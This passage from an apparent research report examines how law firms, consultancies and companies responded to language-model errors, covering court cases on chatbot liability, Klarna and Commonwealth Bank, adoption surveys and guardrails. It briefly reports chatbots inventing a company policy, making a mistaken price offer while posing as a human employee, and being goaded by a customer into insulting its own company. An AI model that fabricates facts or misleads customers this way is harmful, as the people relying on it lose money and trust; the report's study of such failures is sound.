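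The best evidence for such a delay comes from 8am's surveys, whose results for the year after *Mata* are consistent with one. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of respondents who used generative AI themselves rose from 27% to 31%, but the share who said their firm used it fell from 24% to 21%. ABA Journal's *Legal Industry Report 2025* (2025) attributes slow adoption partly to restrictive firm policies, which it traces to concerns about accuracy and ethics.

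The fall is small, though, and part of it may only reflect a rise in the share of respondents who were unsure about their firm, from 10% to 15%. Among those who gave a definite answer, use fell only from about 27% (24 / 90) to 25% (21 / 85). The American Bar Association found a steep rise over the same period. *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (LawNext, 2026) reports that firms still lagged far behind individual lawyers in 8am's autumn 2025 survey, so some of the hesitation may have lasted. But Blake's figures on full implementation show that firms with 20 or more lawyers were adopting AI quickly by 2026.

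Hilborne reports that just over half of British barristers, who argue cases in court, used AI at least once a week in 2026, compared with 89% of in-house lawyers, who mostly advise their employers and rarely face a judge. Barristers were also slightly more likely to worry about hallucinations, at 87% compared with 83% overall. Both differences are what one would expect if the fabricated-citation cases discouraged the lawyers most likely to appear in court. But most barristers are self-employed and have no company to buy the software or train them. Small law firms, which have the same difficulty to a lesser degree, fall in between at 68%. The gap in use is therefore consistent with deterrence but not strong evidence for it.

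Some lawyers do avoid AI on principle. One in Washington State called it "crappy, inaccurate, inconsistent, and unnecessary" (Rigley, 2025, *Task Force Surveys Legal Professionals on AI and Other Emerging Technology*). In Texas, 38% of lawyers did not use AI in 2026, and 59% of those who had chosen not to gave ethical concerns as a reason. That is at most 22% of all Texas lawyers (0.59 × 38%), and their concerns may have been as much about client confidentiality as about invented cases.

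The British figures limit how long any effect can have lasted. Suppose *Mata* led one lawyer in ten to wait a year. Without the case, use in 2024 would have been 51% instead of 41%, but the survey could not show that difference. By 2026, only 6% of respondents did not use AI, so few can still have been waiting. This rules out a large and lasting withdrawal among the lawyers surveyed, but not a delay.

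Evidence that firms are slow to deepen their use of AI is easier to find. Of the British respondents, 43% said their organisation was experimenting with AI but making slow progress. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* reports that at the international firm BCLP, the time needed to vet tools, train staff and set rules has slowed adoption more than any reluctance among its lawyers. Vetting also covers security and cost, so fabricated citations can be only part of the reason for that delay.

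### Consulting reports

Consultants who submit fabricated citations answer to a client instead of a judge, and they usually lose a fee. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report on automated welfare penalties to the country's employment department for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent research and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that a language model had helped to produce the report, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's recommendations still stood.

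Deloitte did not cut back its own use of AI. In October, the same week the refund became news, it announced that it would make Anthropic's model Claude available to some 470,000 employees worldwide. The embarrassment was not enough to make managers postpone the deal, but they had presumably negotiated it long before, so the announcement does not show what they would have decided after the refund.

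KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors, also published a report with invented citations, according to Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (June 2026). Clients who read about both cases have little reason to think that changing firms would solve the problem, so they have good reason to ask for a contract that requires the consultant to disclose any use of AI, check every source and repay the fee if the sources are invented.

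## Customer-service chatbots: legal liability, wrong answers and returns to human staff

Customers read a chatbot's answer as soon as it appears and may spend money because of it before any employee notices a mistake, whereas a lawyer can check a model's citations before filing them. If fear of lawsuits keeps companies from using language models, customer service is a likely place to see it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

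On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for a partial refund within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered him only a C$200 coupon.

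Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. A customer who makes this claim has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was negligent in making the statement, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

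Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate.

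He calculated that Moffatt should have paid C$979.48 instead of C$1,630.36, and awarded him the difference of C$650.88. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, so the award was ten dollars too low.) With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to fellow legal scholars as "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The decision also leaves open whether a company can exclude liability for its chatbot by contract. Air Canada said that its terms of carriage protected it but never gave the tribunal the text, so Rivers did not have to decide the question.

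The Air Canada ruling also did not change the law much. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of rules that already covered companies' pre-programmed tools. A company with good legal advice would probably have expected Air Canada to lose, so it had little reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

The chatbot may not have been a language model. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked.

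### Later rulings

A German court reached a similar result in May 2026, in a case where the chatbot did hallucinate. Two doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick run a cosmetic clinic called Aesthetify. In April 2025 a user asked the clinic's chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment, although neither had completed specialist training. A regional consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued the clinic for unfair competition and has published the judgment.

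The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on accurate text from the clinic, and that customers know AI makes mistakes. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all three arguments. After the association complained, the clinic easily got the chatbot reprogrammed, and the judges took this as evidence that the clinic had enough control to be responsible. They added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it thought customers distrusted the answers.

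The German ruling goes further than *Moffatt* because the association did not have to prove that any customer had lost money. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable for chatbot statements on their own websites, even if the companies took care. The clinic had to pay only €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter, but it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the false claims. The judgment is not final because the court allowed the clinic to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

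In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries on its search pages. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. A Google spokesperson noted in Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* that this ruling was not final either.

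A Chinese court ruled for the developer in a different kind of case. A man surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus, then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim because users must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. The court also held that the chatbot's promise did not express the developer's intention, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

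The Hangzhou decision conflicts with *Moffatt* less than it seems to, since Rivers also required proof of negligence and loss. Liang asked a general assistant about a university that its provider did not run, whereas Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. A retailer whose chatbot misstates the retailer's refund policy could not safely rely on the Hangzhou decision.

DLA Piper's lawyers knew of no comparable American ruling as of June 2026. But California law already prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

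### What organisations did after a public error

Companies have usually corrected or restricted a chatbot after an embarrassing error. Aesthetify switched its chatbot off as soon as it received the complaint. It then brought the chatbot back with an instruction to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and a filter that blocks the German word for "specialist".

In January 2024, the parcel company DPD also switched off the AI part of its British chatbot after a customer got it to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD blamed a system update and said it was updating the AI, which suggests it planned to repair the feature rather than withdraw it permanently. The customer had not relied on a false statement and had no obvious legal claim.

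In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one device logged them out on another. When they wrote to customer support, an AI system that signed its emails "Sam" replied that this was a new policy. No such policy existed, and some users announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. A co-founder apologised, and the company kept using AI to answer support emails but began to label the AI replies.

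A car dealership in Toronto now lets only human employees make buyback offers, after its chatbot made a mistaken one in 2026. Zack Giacomelli was negotiating by text message to sell his BMW back to the dealer and thought he was dealing with an employee called Quinn. Quinn was the chatbot, and it mistook the C$27,162.79 he still owed on his loan for the price the dealer should pay. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), the dealer valued the car at about C$20,000 and at first refused to honour the offer, but gave in after the broadcaster CBC called.

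New York City withdrew its MyCity chatbot, but only after more than two years. It launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. When journalists tested it in 2024, some of its answers would have led owners to break the law, for example by taking a cut of their employees' tips. The city added disclaimers and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would answer, but kept it running.

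At least one of the officials responsible for New York City's chatbot knew about the Air Canada case. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, then the city's commissioner for small business services, who mentioned the case at a panel discussion and added, "That can't happen to government." He evidently took the failure seriously, but the city still kept its chatbot online.

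Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. He presented the decision as a way to save money, but the errors also played a part. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the press reports about the chatbot and suggested cutting it to save money.

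The city still uses AI for other purposes. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the transport department is expanding a trial of AI sensors that analyse street traffic, and that the administration has not stopped other agencies' existing uses wholesale. Those uses may be easier to defend than a chatbot that gives the public legal information.

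### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Commentators often cite the Swedish payments company Klarna as proof that AI failed in customer service. In 2024 Klarna introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. It handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or about two-thirds of customer chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve profit by $40 million that year.

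In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that this can lead to "lower quality". He said Klarna would hire more people so that customers could always reach a human. Many newspapers reported this as a retreat from AI.

Klarna kept using the assistant. The new recruits would replace the "few thousand human agents" whom Klarna employed through outside contractors, according to eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, which still calls the change a sharp reversal. Siemiatkowski denied any retreat and said that AI was getting more customer-service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. It planned to leave easy questions to AI, offer human help as a "VIP experience", and reduce both its own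 headcount and its use of contractors over the long term, according to Customer Experience Dive.

These are Klarna's own figures, and the company has an interest in presenting its AI as a success. But even the critical reports do not describe Klarna switching the assistant off. Siemiatkowski's remarks show that poor quality can lead a company to offer more human service. He was drawing on Klarna's own experience, so the case provides little evidence of how companies react to failures at other companies.

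Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed job cuts linked to AI, but not its decision to use AI. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a "voice bot", which answers and directs incoming calls. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). The employees' union reported that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and let the 45 employees keep their jobs.

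The bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Even if calls had fallen by 2,000 a week as expected, that would have been only about 44 a week for each of the 45 workers, or nine a day, so the forecast may never have justified the cuts. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the union had disputed the bank's figures and campaigned against the redundancies for weeks. Nobody appears to have argued that the voice bot gave customers false information. It may have handled calls badly in other ways, but the published accounts do not explain why calls rose.

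The bank has since extended its use of AI. According to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*, it plans to use its retail bank's AI agent, which connects customers to the right support, in other parts of the business. It has also continued to cut jobs, and Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, attributes the loss of six positions in one round directly to automation. In November 2026 members of parliament questioned the heads of Australia's four largest banks about job losses from AI and offshoring. The political pressure on the bank is therefore mainly about employment, and more reliable chatbots would probably increase that pressure.

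### Spending and staffing across the sector

ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* describes Commonwealth Bank as one of many companies "scrapping plans for automated customer support teams". Surveys of service managers partly support this, but they mostly cover staffing. In March 2025 the research company Gartner polled 163 customer-service leaders and found that 95% planned to keep human agents. It predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations that had expected to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. A company can keep its agents and still buy a chatbot, as Klarna and Commonwealth Bank did.

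Spending records show more directly whether companies are buying AI for this work. Among Ramp's customers, customer success and support teams' share of classified AI spending rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Lower spending by other departments cannot explain much of that rise. If support teams had spent the same amount in both months, all other classified spending would have had to fall by about 95%, but Ramp's total for AI spending reached a record in October.

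The figures still have serious limits. They include only spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and the amount it can assign may have changed. They show which team paid for AI, but not what the team used it for. Kharazian says only that the teams are "possibly" deploying customer chatbots. Customer success teams look after existing business clients, and might use a model to draft emails or summarise accounts. A few large projects could also account for much of the increase, since a small number of companies do most of the AI spending.

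Kharazian adds that support spending has grown less sharply than engineering spending did early in 2026. Still, the increase is evidence against a general retreat from AI in customer service, at least among Ramp's customers.

### Whether liability should deter companies

Liability keeps companies from deploying chatbots only if managers hear about the rulings and conclude that chatbots carry a legal risk that human agents do not. They must also expect the losses to exceed the savings and see no cheaper remedy than doing without the chatbot.

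Managers probably hear about the rulings. Kim knew of the Air Canada case within weeks of the decision or earlier, and lawyers have continued to discuss it. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) explained it to South African companies in October 2026 in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*.

Chatbots add less legal risk than the headlines suggest. If an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, he would have had much the same claim, so replacing a chatbot with people does not remove liability. However, a chatbot may mislead more customers than a badly informed employee would, because it can repeat an error to everyone who asks the same question. If 1,000 passengers had each lost as much as Moffatt, Air Canada would have owed about C$650,000 in damages.

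Klarna's figures allow a rough comparison of losses with savings. At its first-month rate, the assistant would handle 27.6 million conversations a year. Klarna's estimated gain of $40 million works out to about $1.45 per conversation, mostly because human agents cost more. Moffatt's C$812 was worth about US$600. The table shows how many errors a year would cancel the whole gain at different costs per error.

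| Cost of each error | Errors a year that cancel $40 million | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (about the *Moffatt* award) | 66,700 | 1 in 414 |
| $5,000 (about the Toronto dealer's overpayment) | 8,000 | 1 in 3,450 |
| $100,000 | 400 | 1 in 69,000 |
| $1 million | 40 | 1 in 690,000 |

Few misled customers will pursue a claim as far as Moffatt did. If one in 100 of them won an award of that size, the chatbot could mislead almost a quarter of all customers before the awards cancelled the savings. Many customers would have left long before then. Lost business is therefore probably a stronger reason than liability for a company like Klarna to care about wrong answers.

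Besides any award, a company may have to pay lawyers, and bad publicity can cost more than the claim itself. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* quotes Sookman asking whether Air Canada would have been better off settling. These costs might raise the total for a small dispute from $600 to $5,000, but the chatbot would still be profitable if it made errors in one conversation in 5,000.

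Companies also have cheaper remedies than withdrawing a chatbot. Aesthetify stopped the false claims about its doctors with just an extra instruction and a word filter. The Toronto dealer gave one task, setting a price, back to its employees. In terms of the decision rule for a single task, it found the possible loss too high.

The result reverses when a single error is expensive or the company has few conversations to spread the cost over. Even if Aesthetify saved €1.25 per conversation, one €250,000 fine would cancel the savings from 200,000 conversations, probably more than a cosmetic clinic will ever have. A wrong answer about a drug dose, an insurance policy or a mortgage can also cost far more than an airline ticket. Companies facing such risks have good reason to limit the chatbot to questions about opening hours and appointments and let qualified employees answer the rest.

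## Why companies say they hold back or abandon projects

In surveys, managers say directly what holds their companies back, and surveys cover far more companies than court rulings and press reports do. Companies without AI mostly say they have no use for it or do not know enough about it. People who already use it often name accuracy as their main worry but keep using it. Companies that abandon projects tend to say the value was unclear. None of the published results includes an AI failure at another company as a reason, though no survey appears to have asked about that directly.

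### Companies that do not use AI

The best official evidence on non-users comes from a supplement to the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026. About 56% of American firms said they did not plan to use AI in the next six months, and the Bureau asked them why. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the answers for North Carolina, where AI use is close to the national average. Firms there most often said that AI was "not applicable" to their business, followed by a lack of knowledge about what AI can do. They cited both reasons more often than affordability or technical readiness.

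Businesses that call AI "not applicable" may have other reasons for not using it. The owner of a roofing company may have looked at AI and found no use for it, or may never have looked. A pharmacist might give the same answer after reading that chatbots invent facts.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a broader question, whether anything has prevented or delayed a business from adopting AI in the past three months. In June 2026, 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barrier. A lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, and around 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees reported it. Between 7% and 14% of firms named cost, depending on firm size. Fewer named employees' concerns, regulation or a lack of suitable products. The ONS does not mention accuracy in its summary of the answers, so accuracy was probably not a leading barrier, though the survey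 may not have offered it as an answer.

Very small firms give a similar account. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* describes a 2026 survey of 1,320 British micro and small businesses, in which firms said cost, skills and trust held them back. A lack of trust might mean doubts about accuracy, but it could equally mean doubts about privacy or the companies that sell AI.

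Accuracy matters more to non-users who have an obvious use for the technology. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) asked scientists who write computer programs why they did not use AI tools, then sorted their answers. Accuracy came up 40 times, ethical objections 45, privacy 10, and cost or access once. These scientists were individuals deciding about their own work, and they would find it hard to call a coding tool irrelevant. A company probably starts to worry about errors only after it sees a use for AI.

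### Users who worry and carry on

Accuracy ranks much higher in surveys of people closer to the technology. In an older KPMG survey, six in ten British technology leaders named accuracy and possible hallucinations as their biggest concern when adopting generative AI, according to ITPro's *AI hallucinations, accuracy still top concerns for UK tech leaders*. Board members also worried about errors in the underlying data (53%) and bias (43%).

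A newer survey has a similar ranking. In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), software practitioners rated the severity of challenges from 1 to 5. "AI hallucinations and invented facts" scored highest, at 3.4, ahead of privacy and security at 3.1. A score of 3.4 is only a little above the middle of the scale, and it doesn't show how many of these people gave up the tools. Most of the British lawyers surveyed in 2026 used AI despite the same worry.

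Accuracy stands out less when managers choose from a longer list of obstacles. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports on a survey of companies that were investing in AI in late 2024. Budget limits and lack of confidence in accuracy tied for first, at 29% each, followed by resistance from staff (28%), resistance from customers (27%) and a shortage of skills (27%). The margin of error is three percentage points, so the order means little. Asked about generative AI in particular, respondents most often chose data privacy and security risks, at 38% each.

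Some surveys by software companies hardly mention accuracy. CIO Dive describes a September 2025 survey of 1,200 senior managers in six countries, commissioned by the software company ABBYY. About a third said training generative AI models was harder than expected, and slightly fewer said their staff lacked the skills. Integration and governance also caused trouble. *AI initiatives in UK businesses* (Milburn, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 500 British decision-makers for Snowflake, in which the barriers included a lack of skilled workers, poor data quality and departments that do not share information. Snowflake sells software for organising and sharing data, so it has an interest in that result.

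Much of the variation comes from how the question is worded. Suppose that, out of 100 companies, 60 worry about AI's accuracy, 20 have delayed a project because of it, and 2 refuse to use AI at all because of it. Accuracy is then a "concern" for 60% of companies, a "barrier" for roughly 20% and the "reason for not using AI" for 2%.

| Respondents | What the question asked for | Accuracy | Other answers |
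|---|---|---|---|
| British technology leaders | Biggest concern when adopting | 60% | – |
| German software practitioners | Severity of each challenge, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 (highest) | Privacy and security 3.1 |
| Companies investing in AI | Challenges | 29% | Budget 29%, staff resistance 28% |
| British firms with 10 or more employees | Anything that prevented or delayed adoption | Not mentioned | Expertise, cost |
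| Scientists who program without AI | Reasons for not using it | 40 answers | Ethics 45, privacy 10 |
| North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | Reasons for not planning to | Not in the top two | Not applicable, lack of knowledge |

### The 42% figure

The survey of companies investing in AI also found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier, which commentators often cite as evidence of a retreat. 451 Research, a part of S&P Global, surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe online in October and November 2024. On average, respondents whose companies were using or testing AI estimated that their company had dropped 46% of its proof-of-concept projects (early tests of whether an idea works) before production.

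The question covered all kinds of AI, including older systems that follow fixed rules. The answers are also two years old, and models have improved greatly since then.

Companies can adopt AI rapidly while abandoning a large share of their projects. A company that tests ten ideas and puts four into use has abandoned 60% of its projects, but it is using AI more than a company that tests one idea and keeps it. In this survey, 60% of organisations had put generative AI into use, although a year earlier only 47% had expected to get that far.

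The question about dropped projects did not cover the reasons. Elsewhere in the survey, a fifth of respondents said that a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or be cancelled, which is the closest the survey comes to a stated cause. A manager at a manufacturer told 451 Research in an interview that his team kept slowing down executives' AI plans because the benefits did not outweigh the cost of integration.

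One result does fit the idea that companies fear public embarrassment. Respondents with above-average rates of abandonment were 77% more likely than the whole sample to name reputational damage as a concern, and 41% more likely to name resistance from customers. Fear for their reputation may have made them stop, but there are other possible explanations. A company that tries AI on riskier tasks will probably have both more worries and more failed tests, and a company may also start to worry after its own test goes badly. S&P Global suggests that many of the organisations with high abandonment rates explained AI's value poorly or applied it in the wrong places.

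Doubts about accuracy may have led companies to choose a safer kind of AI instead of giving up on AI. A fifth of respondents had fully integrated rules-based AI, which follows predefined logic, and 36% expected to have done so within a year. S&P Global attributes this interest partly to falling confidence in the accuracy of generative models.

### The 95% figure

In July 2025 NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project on infrastructure for AI agents, published *The GenAI Divide*. Its best-known claim was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which many people repeated as "95% of pilots fail". The researchers drew on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 questionnaires from senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects.

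The claim comes from figures on AI tools built for a specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had a tool in use that users or executives credited with a marked effect on productivity or profit. By these figures, one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The remaining 95% of organisations includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. General-purpose chatbots did much better, and about 40% of organisations had put them into use.

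The sample was too small, and drawn too largely from people the researchers could reach at conferences, to give a precise percentage for all companies. An organisation that has not noticed an effect on profit may not have measured it. The researchers also had an interest in their conclusion. They blamed tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to their users and recommended agents that do, which are close to what NANDA develops.

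Unreliability was part of the problem. Participants rated the quality of the model's output as the second-biggest obstacle to expanding a pilot, after reluctance to adopt new tools. But they were describing tools they had tried themselves.

Whether a company counts as getting "no return" depends heavily on the definition. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* reports a June 2026 survey of 60 technology executives at large American companies in finance, healthcare and media. Between 90% and 100% rated their return over the past year as positive, but only 5% to 10% said they were getting a full return. At least half expected a full return to take five or six years. These answers could be reported as near-universal success or as a failure rate of at least 90%. Similarly, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) reports that just 3% of organisations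 told Gartner they had reached their goals for productivity and savings. A company that misses an ambitious goal can still have good reason to keep the tool.

### Projects abandoned in 2026

The newest abandonment figure comes from a SnapLogic press release of 17 November, *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), which reports that 54% of enterprises had dropped such projects because of unclear business value. In the same survey, 85% said they were prepared to scale up AI agents, so many of the companies that had dropped a project evidently planned to continue with others. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, apparently describes the same survey a day later but attributes the abandonment to unclear goals. The two reasons differ, because a project can have a clear goal and still not be worth its cost. SnapLogic sells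 software that connects business systems, including AI agents, to company data.

The figure is lower in the survey that most directly links cutbacks to unreliability. *AI Rollback* (2026) describes research by the company CambrianEdge.ai in which 18% of organisations had abandoned or scaled back AI initiatives after quality failures and problems with adoption. This combines both causes, so the share that pulled back over quality alone could be well below 18%. In the same research, 62% had no defined process for reviewing AI-produced work, so some of the quality failures may have come from a lack of checking as much as from the models.

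The 42%, 54% and 18% figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend. The first covers companies that dropped most of their tests of any kind of AI, the second those that dropped agent projects for one particular reason, and the third those that pulled back for either of two reasons.

Companies also commonly cite budget. Hale (2026), in *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier*, reports that most bosses did not think more money alone would solve the problem and had more trouble with data and misaligned priorities.

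### When an error problem looks like a cost problem

When companies cite "cost" or "unclear value", the underlying problem can be unreliability. Suppose a model saves $4 of work on each task and costs $1 to run, but an employee spends $3.50 worth of time checking the result. The company loses 50 cents per task and ends the project. If the model had been reliable enough to use without checks, the company would have gained $3 per task. In a survey, the manager could truthfully answer that the project cost too much, that its value was unclear or that the model was not accurate enough. Surveys that accept only one answer may therefore undercount unreliability, while those that accept several may include inaccuracy as a reason even where the company would have stopped anyway.

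A stated reason is good evidence that a manager knows about a problem, but weak evidence that the problem changed the decision. The person who answers a survey may not have made the decision, and "unclear business value" sounds better than admitting that the company tested the tool badly. Users' worries are especially hard to interpret because they have not been enough to make the users stop.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying what companies do. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) uses American job advertisements to test whether earlier experience with technology helps companies adopt generative AI. During the pandemic, competition for workers pushed some companies further into remote work than others. A ten-percentage-point increase in a company's remote hiring in 2021–22 raised the share of its advertisements that mentioned generative AI in 2023–24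 by 0.4 points. Among companies whose work AI could help with, those that had already hired more people with data science and machine learning skills were more likely to adopt it. This supports the managers who blame a lack of skills or poor data systems, although job advertisements measure use only indirectly.

Schubert also had a language model classify what executives said about generative AI in earnings calls, the conversations in which listed companies discuss their results with investors. The classification has nine obstacles, including cost, privacy, a lack of talent and doubts about accuracy. It also separates a concern from harm that the company has actually experienced. A worry about data leaks is only an obstacle, while a leak caused by the company's own AI system is harm. (The instructions are not entirely consistent, since one passage treats privacy concerns as a negative experience.)

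A study of visible failures needs this distinction, but Schubert used the calls mainly to find out what companies had invested in and what had helped them. In 47% of the calls that showed a company had adopted generative AI, the company credited earlier work with machine learning or analytics, and in 44% it credited existing data systems. The classification has no label for harm at another company. It also discards remarks about general market trends, so it would probably exclude an executive's comment on a competitor's chatbot unless the comment referred to the executive's own company's plans.

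### Failures in the news and failures in a pilot

A failure in a company's own pilot is usually private, but the company learns far more from it than from a news story. If a chatbot makes 10 serious errors in 200 test replies, the company can estimate an error rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. The errors also involve the company's own documents and customers' questions. Employees who see these errors may turn against the tool, as in the experiments on algorithm aversion.

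A pilot in North Carolina shows that private experience can have more complicated effects. In 2025 the state's Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees eight weeks of access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) compares the answers that 124 of them gave before and after the pilot.

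The share of employees who named accuracy as a concern fell from about 74% to 44%. Their average rating of Copilot's usefulness also fell, from 3.85 to 3.62 out of 5. Their trust in it and their intention to use it hardly changed.

The choice of tasks did change. Before the pilot, about 73% expected to use Copilot for data and charts, but only 43% reported doing so. Use for presentations also fell well short of expectations, while use for summaries and communication roughly matched them. Some employees complained about weak features in Excel and recurring errors. Employees may have worried less about accuracy partly because they had stopped giving Copilot the tasks where it made mistakes, though in a survey this would look like growing confidence.

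Enthusiasm fell most among the employees who had started with the highest hopes. Thirteen of the 19 keenest had become less positive by the end. Eight others went from cautiously positive to sceptical, and their ratings fell by an average of 1.25 points for usefulness and 0.34 points for trust. This group may have been disappointed more by how little Copilot helped them than by its errors, but eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

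The department had trained the participants, banned risky uses and required a person to review all output, so an unsupervised trial might have gone differently. The trial had no comparison group, and Shoghli and colleagues measured employees' intentions, not whether the department later bought the software. Even so, the trial provides more direct evidence of how people respond to a model's faults than any of the surveys of abandoned projects.

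News of a failure elsewhere could deter a company before it starts a pilot. In the NANDA figures, two-thirds of the organisations that evaluated a task-specific tool never piloted it (40 / 60). A legal department that had read about Air Canada might have stopped a customer chatbot at that stage. That decision would not appear in a count of abandoned pilots, nor in a survey of non-users if the company used AI for something else.

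## Human review, restricted uses and other guardrails

A company that worries about a language model's errors can keep the model and limit what it does. Aesthetify added a word filter, the Toronto car dealer stopped letting its chatbot handle pricing, and courts told lawyers to check their citations. If most organisations respond this way, visible failures reduce how much work organisations delegate to language models more than they reduce the number of organisations using them.

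### What the main guardrails do

Each guardrail addresses a particular kind of error and leaves others untouched.

| Guardrail | Error it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A wrong output reaches a customer or a court | The reviewer misses the error |
| Retrieval: software finds relevant documents and the model answers from them | Invented facts | The model misreads a document, or the document is out of date |
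| Limited permissions: the model can reach only certain data and tools | An agent changes or deletes something it should not touch | Wrong answers in text |
| Testing before release | Errors that the testers thought to look for | Unusual requests, or a later update to the model |
| Handover: a chatbot passes hard cases to an employee | Wrong answers to complicated or sensitive questions | The chatbot does not recognise a hard case |
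| Logging: the system records each prompt, reply and action | Errors that nobody could otherwise trace or undo | Nobody reads the log |

Retrieval probably has the best-measured effect. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* cites a study in which general-purpose models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their answers to checkable questions about US federal cases. Magesh and colleagues found a rate of 17% to 33% for legal research tools with retrieval. The two studies used different questions, and the models they tested are now old, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much retrieval reduces hallucination.

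Testing catches some errors but misses others. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on an August 2026 survey of 140 readers and panel members of the technology site VentureBeat. Among those whose organisations test AI before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers in the past year. This does not mean the tests are useless, because the figure excludes the failures they prevented, and a company that releases dozens of features may have had only one that failed this way.

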